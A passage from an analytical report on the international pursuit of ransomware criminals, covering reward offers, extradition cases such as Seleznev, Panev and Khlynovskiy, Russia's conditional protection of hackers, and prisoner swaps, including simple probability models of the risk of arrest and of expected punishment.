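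The Bogachev offer was different because prosecutors had already charged him by name and the FBI believed he was in Russia. More than 11 years later, he has not been arrested. The Media Land offer also came late, eight months after sanctions had named the same three suspects, according to CiberCuba's *Estados Unidos ofrece recompensa de 10 millones de dólares por tres hackers* (2026). In September 2026 the department offered $10 million for information on the whereabouts of Amir Yaryab, who allegedly commands the cyber forces of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Greig's *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (2026). Even if an informant told the Americans where he was, Iran would be very unlikely to arrest one of its own commanders.

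In Dark Reading's 2021 article *State Dept. to Pay Up to $10M for Information on Foreign Cyberattacks*, the security specialist Austin Berglas objected that many suspects lived in countries that would not extradite them. According to the article, the United States had indicted 18 Russians over election interference and other state hacking, and none had come to trial there.

Late offers can still be useful. A tip about a foreign holiday could lead to an arrest, and evidence that Russian officials direct Media Land would help justify further sanctions. The offers are also cheap, because the department pays only for information that helps. The inspector general estimated that the department spent about $2.7 million over three years running Rewards for Justice, including the cost of its six staff.

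Rewards have a better record against other kinds of suspect. The inspector general credits Rewards for Justice with a role in the arrest of Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and the State Department credits its narcotics programme with bringing 73 major traffickers to justice by 2019. These successes depended on someone being able to arrest the suspect once he was found.

No arrest of a ransomware criminal has been publicly credited to a reward. An American court sentenced Artem Stryzhak to 70 months in prison for ransomware attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*). The reward offer for his alleged partner, Tymoshchuk, does not seem to explain Stryzhak's capture, because the department excluded a "known co-conspirator", presumably Stryzhak, when it announced the offer in September 2025. The offer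 was more than a year old and still open when the court sentenced Stryzhak.

### Do rewards work?

There appears to be no published study that tests whether rewards help to catch cybercriminals. The official totals are not enough to tell, because they omit offers that produced nothing and do not separate out suspects whom police would have caught anyway. A fair test would compare similar suspects with and without a reward, which would be difficult because the department tends to make its largest offers for the most harmful and best-protected people. Rewards could look useless even if they helped a little.

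Better records would at least show how often the department pays. The law requires it to report every reward to Congress within 30 days, in secret if necessary. Of the 19 payments the inspector general examined, the department had reported six late and 13 not at all. He also found no sign that it had ever submitted the annual report on the programme's costs.

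## Arresting suspects when they travel

A reward can buy police a suspect's address, but they can do little with it while he stays in the haven. They get their chance if he enters a country that will arrest him, whether to take a holiday, change planes or live there.

### From warrant to handover

Prosecutors first need charges and an arrest warrant, which they often keep sealed. In the United States, they can file a criminal complaint more quickly than they can get an indictment. The complaint is an agent's sworn statement of the evidence, which a judge must approve. In *United States of America v. Rostislav Panev*, the US Department of Justice's sealed complaint against an alleged LockBit developer, the agent swore to the evidence by telephone.

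Investigators then have to find out where the suspect is going. Many countries make airlines send passenger lists before a flight, and border officers compare the names with lists of wanted people. Informants, phone records and holiday photographs can also help. Police rarely explain how they learned of a suspect's trip. Italian officers arrested Xu Zewei, the alleged Chinese contract hacker, at Malpensa airport on a Texas court's warrant, according to The Brussels Times' *Italy extradites Chinese hacker to the U.S*. The airport arrest suggests, but does not prove, that police found him through his travel records.

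The next step is to ask for the arrest, and there are two main ways to do it. One is a red notice, which Interpol circulates to police in its member countries at the request of one of them. Each country decides what legal force to give a red notice, and the United States does not treat one as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Interpol's constitution also bars the organization from getting involved in political, military, religious or racial matters. Russia and China are members, so a notice could reach officials who might warn the suspect, unless the requesting country asks Interpol to restrict who sees it.

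The other way is to send a request, which fewer people see, directly to the country where the suspect is. Israeli police arrested Panev on such a request. Finnish police, by contrast, used a red notice in April 2026 to arrest Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of belonging to the hacking group Scattered Spider, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*.

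Police usually first hold a suspect under a provisional arrest while the requesting country prepares its full file. Treaties set a deadline, commonly 40 to 60 days, and the suspect may go free if the country misses it. Local courts also have to approve his detention before then. Armenia released the alleged leader of Black Basta, another ransomware group, within days of detaining him in 2024.

Police can arrest a suspect on a warrant before a grand jury indicts him. A Tennessee court issued a warrant for Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh citizen, two days before Italian police arrested him in Rimini on 30 July 2025, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Il super-hacker Khlynovskiy “tenta” l’Italia* (2026). A grand jury indicted him three weeks after the arrest. The timing of the warrant suggests that investigators already knew where he was and hurried to get it before he went home.

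A judge in the arresting country then holds an extradition hearing to check that police have the right person, that the treaty covers the offence and that nothing bars the transfer, such as an earlier trial for the same acts. The judge does not decide whether the suspect is guilty, but some countries require a certain amount of evidence. If the judge agrees to the extradition, a minister usually makes the final decision, and the suspect may be able to appeal against both decisions.

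By February 2026, Khlynovskiy's extradition needed only the Italian justice minister's approval, according to Il Tempo's *Attacco cyber a sanità Usa, la moglie dell'hacker kazako arrestato in Italia* (2026). His wife wrote to the minister that her husband's skills could help protect Italian infrastructure. His lawyer asked the authorities to hear what Khlynovskiy knew before deciding, and said he was ready to go to an administrative court. Italy extradited Khlynovskiy anyway, more than 15 months after his arrest.

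Ukraine was much faster with a foreigner living in Kyiv whom the FBI wanted over the Ryuk ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Alleged Ryuk Initial Access Broker Extradited to the US* dates his arrest to April 2025. A district court ordered him held for extradition, prosecutors checked the request, and Ukraine handed him over on 18 June, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine extradites international cybercrime group member to USA* (2025).

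### Three rules that protect the suspect

Dual criminality means that a country extradites only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law. Treaties usually add a minimum penalty, often a possible sentence of more than a year. The two laws need not share a name or wording. American prosecutors charge Khlynovskiy with, among other things, threatening to publish intimate images, a crime under the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act. Threatening to publish a patient's photographs unless someone pays is also extortion in Italy, so an Italian judge can find dual criminality without an Italian version of that act.

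The dual criminality rule, which limits extradition to conduct that is a crime in both countries, rarely protects ransomware criminals, since hacking, extortion and money laundering are crimes almost everywhere. It matters more for offences that only some countries recognise. Lawyers for Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018, invoked it because the American case against her involved sanctions on Iran. A ban on training AI models above a certain capability would be hard to enforce through extradition from any country that had not passed a similar law.

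The political-offence exception allows a country to refuse an extradition request if the crime is political. Treason and spying are the standard examples, and many modern treaties exclude murder and other serious violence from the exception. A hacker who locks a hospital's files for money will struggle to use it, but one who steals documents for a government has a better argument. Prosecutors can weaken that argument by charging fraud and computer intrusion instead of espionage, as they did with Xu. Courts and ministers may also refuse if they think the prosecution is politically motivated or the suspect would not be treated fairly. Khlynovskiy's wife made a claim of this kind when she wrote that a citizen of a non-Western country might face disproportionately harsh conditions in America.

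The third rule, specialty, limits the trial to the offences for which the other country surrendered the suspect. Without it, a government could request someone for fraud and then try him for an offence the other country would not have surrendered him for. If prosecutors discover more crimes after the transfer, they generally have to get that country's consent or wait until the defendant has been free to leave and has chosen to stay. They therefore have a reason to prepare all their charges before making the request, even though the delay might let the suspect go home.

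### Seleznev, Panev, Ptitsyn and Khlynovskiy

In 2011 a grand jury indicted Roman Seleznev of Vladivostok, the hacker whom the FSB had apparently warned in 2009. The indictment stayed sealed until his arrest in 2014, according to JURIST's *Russia man receives longest-ever cybercrime sentence* (2017). He had gone on holiday to the Maldives, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Many Russian cybercriminals thought they were safe there, but American officials had made a secret deal with the government, according to Krebs on Security (2017). The officials flew Seleznev to Guam, an American territory, without an extradition hearing, and more than a month later to Washington State for trial.

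Russia called the arrest illegal, and Seleznev said the Americans had kidnapped him. On appeal, he argued that they had broken an extradition treaty and should have told Russia about the arrest. The appeal judges replied that the United States had no extradition treaty with the Maldives, according to Courthouse News. The lack of a treaty had attracted suspects to the Maldives, but it also meant Seleznev had no treaty rights to rely on. A jury convicted him on 38 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He served about ten years before he returned to Russia in a prisoner swap in 2024.

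Panev's arrest in August 2024 followed the usual procedure. He is a citizen of Russia and Israel and had probably been living in Israel. American prosecutors had charged him before the arrest, but the complaint became public only while he was in Israeli custody. Israel extradited him seven months after the arrest, and an American judge ordered him held for trial.

The arrest also gave investigators Panev's computer. It held administrator credentials for a repository of LockBit's source code and access to the group's control panel, according to the US Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. Prosecutors say Panev admitted to writing code for the group, and that its leader had paid him more than $230,000. Police who only seize a group's servers would not normally get a suspect's own computer or his answers to their questions.

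South Korean police arrested Evgenii Ptitsyn, the Russian who ran the Phobos ransomware operation, in May 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Phobos ransomware leader pleads guilty, faces up to 20 years in prison*. SecurityWeek's *Russian Ransomware Operator Pleads Guilty in US* gives the month as June. South Korea extradited him that November. American prosecutors published the charges only after he had appeared in court, according to the US Department of Justice's *Phobos Ransomware Administrator Extradited from South Korea to Face Cybercrime Charges*. The announcement does not give the date of the indictment, so the time from charge to custody is unclear. Ptitsyn pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.77 million and pay at least $39.3 million in restitution. The court scheduled his sentencing for July.

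Khlynovskiy first appeared in a Tennessee court on 16 November 2026, according to Legal Reader's *Suspected Ransomware Group Member Extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors accuse him of belonging to the 8-Digits Team, which the FBI says demanded more than $500 million from hospitals, schools and other victims. Il Fatto Quotidiano mentions payments of only $8 million, from a software company and a hospital. His trial is due to start on 19 January 2027, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service, and he faces up to 27 years in prison.

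### Which suspects had left a haven

Some suspects arrested while travelling lived in countries whose police would have arrested them at home, although officials often present all such arrests as proof that criminals cannot hide abroad. Khlynovskiy, for example, lived in Kyiv and was on a family holiday when Italian police caught him. Ukrainian investigators gave American officials significant help with his case, and Ukrainian authorities had already arrested the Ryuk suspect in Kyiv. The holiday may have made the arrest easier, but the United States probably did not have to wait for it.

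Other suspects lived in havens but were arrested abroad. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, pressured victims who were slow to pay a gang of former Conti members. Police in Georgia arrested him in December 2023, and an American judge later sentenced him to 102 months in prison, according to Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026). He reached the United States eight months after his arrest, according to ITPro's *Ransomware negotiator sentenced for role in major cyber crime group*. Aleksei Volkov of St. Petersburg helped ransomware groups break into American companies' networks. Italian police arrested him in Rome, and he was sentenced to 81 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice (2026).

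Irish police arrested Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian living in Ireland who had worked with Conti, in July 2023 at the request of the United States. The proceedings lasted until October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice, whose *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) reports his sentence. Artem Stryzhak, who attacked companies for the Nefilim group, was living in Barcelona, according to *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (Greig, 2026). The Ryuk suspect in Kyiv appears to be Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian whose two-year sentence Greig (2026) describes in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*.

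| Suspect | Lived in | Arrested | Reached US custody | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznev | Russia | Maldives, July 2014 | July 2014 | 27 years |
| Zolotarjovs | Russia | Georgia, December 2023 | August 2024 | 102 months |
| Xu | China | Italy, July 2025 | April 2026 | Lawyer says police have the wrong man |
| Lytvynenko | Ireland | Ireland, July 2023 | October 2025 | 4 years |
| Stryzhak | Spain | Spain, June 2024 | April 2025 | 70 months |
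| Vardanyan | Ukraine | Ukraine, April 2025 | June 2025 | 2 years |
| Khlynovskiy | Ukraine | Italy, July 2025 | November 2026 | Trial due January 2027 |
| Panev | Probably Israel | Israel, August 2024 | March 2025 | Held for trial |
| Stokes | Probably a cooperating country | Finland, April 2026 | June 2026 | Held in custody |
| Ptitsyn | Unclear | South Korea, May or June 2024 | November 2024 | Pleaded guilty |

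Stokes is a citizen of the United States and Estonia, and nothing in the charges suggests that he lived in a haven. Ptitsyn is Russian, and Lyngaas treated his capture as a case of the FBI waiting for a suspect to leave Russia, but American officials did not say in their announcements where he lived before the arrest. Of the ten suspects in the table, only three had clearly been living in a haven. The table covers cases that became news, so this proportion is only a rough guide.

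In November 2026 FBI director Kash Patel gave much larger numbers. Over 21 months the bureau had recorded 84 foreign transfers of custody, up 71 percent, and 157 extraditions, up 121 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands*. If Patel was comparing them with an earlier period of the same length, the combined total roughly doubled, from about 120 to 241.

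These figures cover far more than hacking. A "transfer of custody" presumably means a handover without formal extradition, such as a deportation. Bacall (2026), in *Patel says FBI is 'manhunting' terror suspects around the globe*, reports that Patel also used the term for the capture of a senior member of a Venezuelan gang and an alleged terrorist linked to Iran. A US Department of Justice list of extraditions includes a man whom Mexico sent back to face two murder charges and an American whom Georgia returned over alleged child sexual abuse. Such suspects had fled the United States or lived in countries that extradite to it.

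The figures therefore do not show that Russia or China has become less safe for criminals. In all 241 cases, the government holding the suspect was willing to hand him over or could be persuaded to. The increase could reflect more FBI effort, better relations with some governments or more requests for ordinary fugitives. Measuring how well travel arrests work against havens would require the FBI to publish how many of the suspects had been living in one and how many other people it had charged were still there.

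By March 2025, American prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven alleged LockBit members. Three were in custody, all arrested outside Russia: Panev in Israel, Mikhail Vasiliev in Canada and Ruslan Astamirov in the United States. The other four, including Khoroshev, were Russians who remained at large despite public charges and sanctions.

### Lures

Investigators sometimes use a lure, tricking a suspect into traveling somewhere they can arrest him. In 2000 the FBI created a fake security company in Seattle, called Invita, and invited two Russian hackers, Alexey Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov, to a job interview. The two men had been breaking into American companies' computers and demanding money. They flew in from Russia that November and demonstrated their skills on computers that secretly recorded their passwords, and agents arrested them the same day.

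The agents then used the passwords to copy data from the hackers' servers in Russia. Gorshkov argued that this was an illegal search, but the judge allowed the evidence. Gorshkov received three years in prison and Ivanov four. Russia's FSB opened a criminal case against one of the agents for accessing the servers without Russia's permission. The lure was easier to defend than the search, because both men had boarded the plane voluntarily.

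American law puts few limits on lures such as false job offers. Even abduction does not necessarily prevent a trial. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom men working for American agents had abducted from his office, because the extradition treaty did not forbid abduction. The Justice Department still requires prosecutors to consult its international office before using a lure, since some countries consider lures a violation of their sovereignty.

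Lures are riskier when the arrest would happen in a third country, because its courts may refuse to extradite someone who was tricked into coming. Germany's constitutional court allowed extradition in such a case in 2003, after an American informant had persuaded a Yemeni man to fly to Frankfurt. The judges distinguished deception from force or threats. Other countries might be stricter, and if a court refused, the suspect would go home knowing about the charges.

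A lure also depends on the suspect not knowing he is wanted. Gorshkov and Ivanov believed they were going to meet a client or employer. A suspect whose photo is on the FBI's website has good reason to distrust an unexpected job offer abroad.

### The odds for someone who travels

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a wanted man has a 5 percent chance of arrest each time he leaves the haven, and that each trip is an independent risk. His chance of avoiding arrest on ten trips is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so his chance of arrest is

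1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If a suspect runs an independent 5 percent risk of arrest on each foreign trip, the chance of being arrested within 20 trips is about 64 percent. Someone who takes two foreign holidays a year makes that many trips in ten years, so prosecutors may find it worthwhile to keep charges sealed for years.

If publicity makes the same man cut his travel from ten trips to two, his total risk of arrest abroad falls from 40 percent to just under 10 percent, and if he stays at home it falls to zero. More border officers may know his name by then, but his risk on each of the two trips would have to rise from 5 percent to about 23 percent to bring the total back to 40 percent.

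Some trips are also riskier than others. If only three of the ten are to countries that might arrest him, and the others are safe, his total risk is about 14 percent. Suspects can learn from each other's mistakes too. After Seleznev was arrested in the Maldives, other Russian hackers had reason to avoid the country.

Charges can therefore lead to a suspect's arrest if he travels. If he stays in the safe haven to avoid arrest, he loses foreign holidays, the use of property abroad and perhaps visits to relatives, but he keeps his computer and internet connection. Some members of Evil Corp, for example, kept attacking companies after the 2019 charges.

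Being unable to travel safely might also persuade a few suspects to give themselves up. Ilya Angelov of Tolyatti, Russia, helped run a network of infected computers and sold access to ransomware groups. He travelled to the United States voluntarily to face the charges and was sentenced to 24 months in prison, fined $100,000 and ordered to forfeit $1.6 million, according to Help Net Security's *Botnet operator behind $14 million in ransomware extortion payments gets 24 months* (2026). He may have wanted to travel freely again, but the article does not give his reasons.

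## How the protecting state responds

Russian officials usually leave ransomware criminals alone, but since 2022 they have arrested some hackers, released others and bargained with foreign governments to get a few back. Foreign pressure on a haven could make its protection less reliable, or it could persuade the government that its criminals are worth protecting.

### Protection with conditions

Recorded Future has published the fullest account of how Russia makes these choices. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) described ties between Russian officials and cybercriminals as well established but diffuse. In *Dark Covenant 3.0*, which came out in October 2025, Recorded Future's analysts sort these ties into three kinds:

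- Direct ties, in which officials give criminals work to do or take information from them.
- Indirect ties, such as payments for protection.
- Tacit tolerance, in which officials make no deal but look the other way while the attacks suit them.

Conti's leaked chats contain hints of all three. A member called Professor gave Russian military intelligence a list, possibly of past victims, to look over. He also said that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19, and his messages suggest that he either informed for them or bribed them. Conti also broke into the American military contractor Academi in 2020, and the analysts cannot tell whether the hackers were ordered to do it or acted out of patriotism.

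The analysts conclude that protection in Russia is conditional. They say officials shelter groups that supply intelligence or do useful work, and sacrifice those that cause more embarrassment than they are worth.

The analysts compared Western police announcements, Russian legal and media statements, and criminals' posts on forums and Telegram, mostly from May 2024 to September 2025. They also used leaked chats. They treat all of this as "indicators, not dispositive proof", which is sensible, because criminals boast about their connections and a leak may leave out important conversations. They also think Russia made arrests it never publicised, so some people who seem untouched may have been arrested.

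Some of the report's conclusions are stronger than this evidence supports. Its key findings claim that the chats expose direct coordination between criminal leaders and intelligence intermediaries, but the fuller discussion calls the evidence in Conti's case anecdotal and cannot identify the officials. The company also sells information about such threats, so it has some incentive to tell a striking story.

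### Whom Russia arrested

Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and UAPS, an anonymous payment system, laundered money for hackers. In September 2024 American and Dutch authorities seized their domains. The United States also sanctioned Cryptex and charged Sergey Ivanov, a Russian it linked to both services. A week later, Russian police carried out 148 searches, took 96 suspects to Moscow and seized 1.5 billion roubles, about $16 million, according to The Record's *Russia arrests nearly 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange*.

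Recorded Future's analysts think a week was too short to prepare such a large operation. They infer that Russian investigators had been watching the services for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it worthwhile. That is plausible, but the investigators may also have hurried because the suspects knew they had been exposed and could flee.

In April 2025 Russian police arrested two executives of the hosting company Aeza, Arseniy Penzyev and Yuri Bozoyan, for allegedly hosting a darknet drug market called BlackSprut. Foreign sanctions could not have prompted the arrests, because the United States did not sanction Aeza until July, and Britain did not until September.

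Senior members of Trickbot and Conti fared much better. The analysts had seen no Russian action against Vitaly Kovalev or three other alleged Trickbot members whom German police named in May 2025. But Russian media reported the arrest of a less prominent member, Fyodor Andreev, or "Angelo", in July 2024, two months after the Germans named him. Another less prominent Conti member, "Bio", told a colleague that masked men had nearly broken every bone in his body. The police then released him but kept his car and house, according to Computer Weekly's *Ransomware*.

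| Target | Known or alleged use to the state | Foreign action beforehand | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptex and UAPS | None reported | Seizures, sanctions and charges | 96 suspects detained |
| Aeza executives | Company hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign | No sanctions yet | Two arrests over a drug market |
| Kovalev, alleged Trickbot and Conti leader | A fellow criminal linked him to the FSB | Wanted notices and sanctions | None seen |
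| Andreev, alleged Trickbot member | None reported | Wanted notice | Reported arrest, outcome unclear |
| Mikhail Matveyev, ransomware suspect | None reported | Reward of up to $10 million | Reported arrest in November 2024 |
| REvil members | None reported | Request from the United States | 14 detained, eight tried |

### Does usefulness decide?

Recorded Future's explanation fits Kovalev and Cryptex well. It does not fit Aeza, which had helped a pro-Kremlin campaign and had its headquarters in a building that had belonged to the Wagner mercenary group. The analysts suggest that hosting a drug market for Russians was too politically sensitive. If so, even a useful company loses its protection when it causes enough trouble at home.

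The explanation is also hard to test. A fair test would need evidence of each person's usefulness from before the police decided whether to arrest him, and outsiders rarely have it. Inferring that Kovalev is useful because the police have not arrested him, and that Ivanov was not useful because they did, assumes that the explanation is true.

Rivalry between agencies may explain part of the pattern. The Investigative Committee, which handles major criminal cases, led the Cryptex operation. Some Conti members believed the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while ordinary police were on the Americans' side. A criminal's fate might therefore depend on which agency reached him first and whom he had paid. Recorded Future's analysts acknowledge that their account leaves out bribery and such rivalries.

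In April 2026 a court in the UAPS case confiscated flats, cars, cash, gold and diamonds from Dmitry Dokuchaev, a former FSB officer, and his family, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology site. Investigators called him the payment system's "largest user". He is on an FBI wanted list for hacking and had already served time in Russia for treason. His past usefulness to the FSB did not protect him, perhaps because he had fallen out with it. The confiscation also suggests that the UAPS case was more than a show for foreign governments, since Russian authorities were still pursuing people connected to it 18 months later.

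Usefulness is probably one of several things that matter, along with bribes, harm to Russians, and the cost of foreign complaints.

### REvil

Russia has prosecuted ransomware suspects at America's request at least once. In 2021 President Joe Biden urged President Vladimir Putin to act against hackers attacking American companies. In January 2022 Russian authorities raided homes across the country and detained 14 alleged members of REvil. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), an article on DataBreaches, reports that Russia made the arrests at the request of the United States.

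Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and cooperation largely ended, but the case continued for more than three years. Prosecutors took only eight of the 14 to court, and charged them over stolen payment cards instead of ransomware. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between 4.5 and 6 years, according to SecurityWeek, which cites the state news agency TASS.

In June 2025 a court in St. Petersburg sentenced the other four to five years and freed them immediately because they had already spent about 41 months in custody. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) gives their longest sentence as five years and the longest in the earlier group as six and a half. Russian law can count a day of pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so the 41 months may have counted as about 61, enough to cover a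 five-year sentence.

These men were sentenced to time served, after almost three and a half years in prison. Recorded Future's analysts call the sentences suspended, which would mean no time in prison, and treat them as a sign of leniency, though their own timeline lists them correctly. The court also took more than $1 million in cash and two BMWs from one of the men, Andrei Bessonov. American courts have given some ransomware criminals longer terms, but Lytvynenko, the Conti member whom Ireland extradited, received only four years.

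The case is still weak evidence that Russia would help again. Daniil Shchukin, whom German police later named as REvil's head, was not among the eight defendants. One REvil member told DataBreaches that the FSB had questioned him for about two hours and let him go. Russia also did not try the defendants for the ransomware attacks that Biden had complained about, although it might have lacked the evidence once the Americans stopped cooperating.

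### Helping suspects abroad

A haven's government can also try to rescue suspects arrested abroad, for example by requesting their extradition itself. Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik in 2017 at the request of the United States, which accused him of running a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered criminals' money. Russia and France then requested his extradition too.

A country that receives competing extradition requests has to choose between them. Under extradition treaties, it usually has to consider how serious the offences are, where they took place, the suspect's nationality and the dates of the requests. If the suspect's own country files a request, his lawyers can propose sending him there instead, and a minister has a legal reason to agree. Greece sent Vinnik to France first, and he did not reach the United States until 2022, five years after his arrest. He pleaded guilty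 there to laundering billions of dollars.

Russia's interior ministry opened its own investigation to stop Vinnik's extradition to the United States, according to Recorded Future. When he returned to Russia in a swap in February 2025, the authorities dropped the case and he went free. That strongly suggests the Russian charges were meant mainly to bring him home.

Police in Yerevan, Armenia, arrested Oleg Nefedov, the alleged leader of the ransomware group Black Basta, at 11 a.m. on Friday 21 June 2024. Armenia had already received and translated the extradition documents. A judge had to order his detention within 72 hours, and the court scheduled the hearing for Monday, an hour before the deadline. According to Computer Weekly, the court missed the deadline without explanation, and Nefedov left custody at 4 p.m.

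Cyber Daily's *Black Basta ransomware leader slips away from courtroom* (2025) gives a different version, in which officials let him out for a walk and he got into a car and drove off in front of them. In both versions he escaped because of a serious failure by the Armenian authorities.

Black Basta's leader, who used the name Tramp, went silent on the day of Nefedov's arrest. He returned on 3 July and said, in a chat that later leaked, that police had caught him and that he had escaped with help from "our number 1". A colleague asked whether he meant Putin, and Tramp would not answer. Anonymous sources told Computer Weekly's French sister site that Tramp was Nefedov. CyberScoop's *Black Basta’s alleged ringleader identified as authorities raid homes of other members* reports that German police later named Nefedov as the group's alleged leader, but no court has tested the allegation.

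Tramp had good reason to exaggerate, since a reputation for having friends in the Kremlin might deter rivals and police. Armenian courts have released other wanted people without obvious help from Moscow. According to OCCRP's *Armenia court frees Russian wanted by US*, a judge refused to detain Sergei Mironov while the authorities processed an extradition request from the United States, which accused him of illegally transferring military technology. In June 2026 Armenia released Mikhail Verbitsky, a mathematician wanted by Russia, because Moscow had not filed a formal extradition request, according to Meduza's *Russian math professor freed in Armenia* (2026).

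However, both Mironov and Verbitsky had to stay in Armenia, while Nefedov was able to leave. The paperwork in his case was also ready. It is therefore reasonable to suspect Russian help, but the only direct evidence is Tramp's own account.

Tramp did not seem to trust his protectors to save him again. He advised a colleague, Chuck, to stay at home, and Chuck cancelled a trip to Kaliningrad, a part of Russia separated from the rest of the country by EU territory.

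### Prisoner swaps

Russia has also recovered criminals through prisoner exchanges. The August 2024 swap freed Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman whom an American court had sentenced to nine years for his part in a $93 million scheme to trade shares using hacked company information. Recorded Future's analysts think both men's connections helped them, since Klyushin's company had contracts with the Kremlin and Seleznev's father was a member of the Russian parliament.

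Connections less easily explain the case of Daniil Kasatkin, a 26-year-old Russian basketball player whom French police arrested at a Paris airport in June 2025. The United States accused him of involvement in a ransomware group, and he faced up to 25 years in prison. A French court ordered his extradition on 29 October, according to Charter 97's *Moscow And Paris Exchange Frenchman Vinatier For Russian Kasatkin* (2026). France instead sent him back to Russia on 8 January 2026.

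In return, Russia freed Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher. He was serving three years for breaking Russia's "foreign agent" law and faced new espionage charges, according to AP (2026). TASS's *Basketballer Kasatkin detained in France exchanged for French national Vinatier* (2026) reports that Putin pardoned him. Paris and Moscow had recently signalled that they wanted to restore ties, according to RFE/RL's *Diplomatic Breakthrough* (2026), so Kasatkin may simply have been the prisoner France had available.

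The deal shows that an arrest in a friendly country does not guarantee a trial in the country that requested it. France wanted to bring its own citizen home, and American prosecutors lost their suspect after a court had approved his extradition. The deal also gives Russia a reason to detain foreigners it can exchange later.

### What a swap does to the expected punishment

Suppose a criminal has a probability *a* of being caught abroad and would then serve *S* years. There is a probability *s* that his government gets him back in a swap after he has spent *T* years in custody. His expected time in prison is

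*a*[(1 − *s*)*S* + *sT*].

The possibility of a swap reduces his expected punishment by the fraction *s*(1 − *T*/*S*). A swap therefore helps him most if it is likely and comes early in a long sentence.

The table assumes a 40 percent chance of arrest, as in the earlier example of ten trips, and a seven-year sentence. Without swaps, the criminal's expected prison time would be 2.8 years. Kasatkin spent 201 days in custody, or about 0.55 years, and Klyushin spent about 3.4 years.

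| Chance of a swap after arrest | Expected years if a swap comes as fast as Kasatkin's | Expected years if it comes as fast as Klyushin's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An ordinary affiliate with a 10 percent chance of being swapped would fear prison almost as much as one with no chance. A well-connected leader who was almost sure of rescue could lose most of that fear. But he would still have to consider the wait, since Seleznev spent about ten years in custody and Vinnik more than seven. Criminals may also overestimate their chances, because the news covers swaps but not the many prisoners who are never exchanged.

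Ties to the Russian state do not always protect suspects who travel. Thai police arrested Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, at a resort in Phuket in November 2025, and Thailand extradited him to the United States, where he has pleaded not guilty to hacking. RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* quotes a Dutch security expert who suggested that Obrezko might have overestimated his protection. The United States extradited three Russians on cybercrime charges between June and early September 2026 (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, 2026), including one from Georgia (Warminsky, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*, 2026). Russia could still try to get them back in a prisoner exchange.

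A government can also keep valuable people out of foreign police's reach by restricting their travel, as China has done with some AI staff.

### Weaker protection or more valuable criminals

Some evidence suggests that outside pressure made Russian protection less reliable. Russian police raided Cryptex a week after the foreign seizures, and Andreev was reportedly arrested two months after German police named him. Criminals also took Russian arrests seriously. When police arrested someone linked to REvil in November 2023, Black Basta wiped the wallets and other data it had shared with him. After the Cryptex raids, some forum users hesitated to use similar services.

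Chuck was paying someone every month to protect him from the FSB, and feared that its officers would extort money from him or force him to work for them. If foreign charges make a criminal more dependent on such protection, they may cost him money even though he is never tried. But the money would go to corrupt officials, who would have more reason to keep him in business.

Recorded Future's analysts also argue that Russia now uses cybercriminals as bargaining chips, and that prisoner swaps weaken deterrence for the most important ones. Foreign pressure may not have taught Russia to value them, since the FSB had apparently warned Seleznev about an American investigation in 2009, and Russia began trying to recover Vinnik years before Operation Endgame. Foreign arrests probably gave Moscow more people to bargain for without much changing its view of them.

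The evidence suggests that launderers, hosting companies and middle-ranking members have more to fear from Russian police than they did before 2022, but the leaders foreign investigators most want still seem safe at home. It is unclear how much of this change foreign pressure caused, because the Aeza arrests had a domestic explanation and officials may have raided some criminals to take their money.

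The case against the ransomware group Qilin may provide a new test of Russia's protection. German investigators gained access to the computer of Vladimir K., the alleged developer whom Japan extradited in October 2026, and learned that he planned to visit Japan. They also identified three more alleged leaders, who may be in Russia, according to a *Der Spiegel* report translated by Charter 97. If Russia arrests these three and charges them over ransomware, that would be much stronger evidence that its protection has weakened than the raids on people who moved the money.

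## What the operations did to ransomware as a whole

When police break up one ransomware group, its affiliates can join another. A study of many groups found that some disappeared after the authorities acted against them and others carried on. Yearly totals of payments and victims are a better measure of whether ransomware has declined than the fate of individual groups, but the two totals conflict.

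### A study of 29 interventions

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, a 2024 conference paper by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, used a list of 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on their leak sites up to 4 March 2024. To find out which groups the authorities had acted against, the researchers ran 670 Google searches, pairing each group with each of five measures: arrests, sanctions, freezing cryptocurrency, taking down leak sites and releasing decryptors, which are free tools that unlock victims' files. They found 36 actions, which they grouped into 29 interventions.

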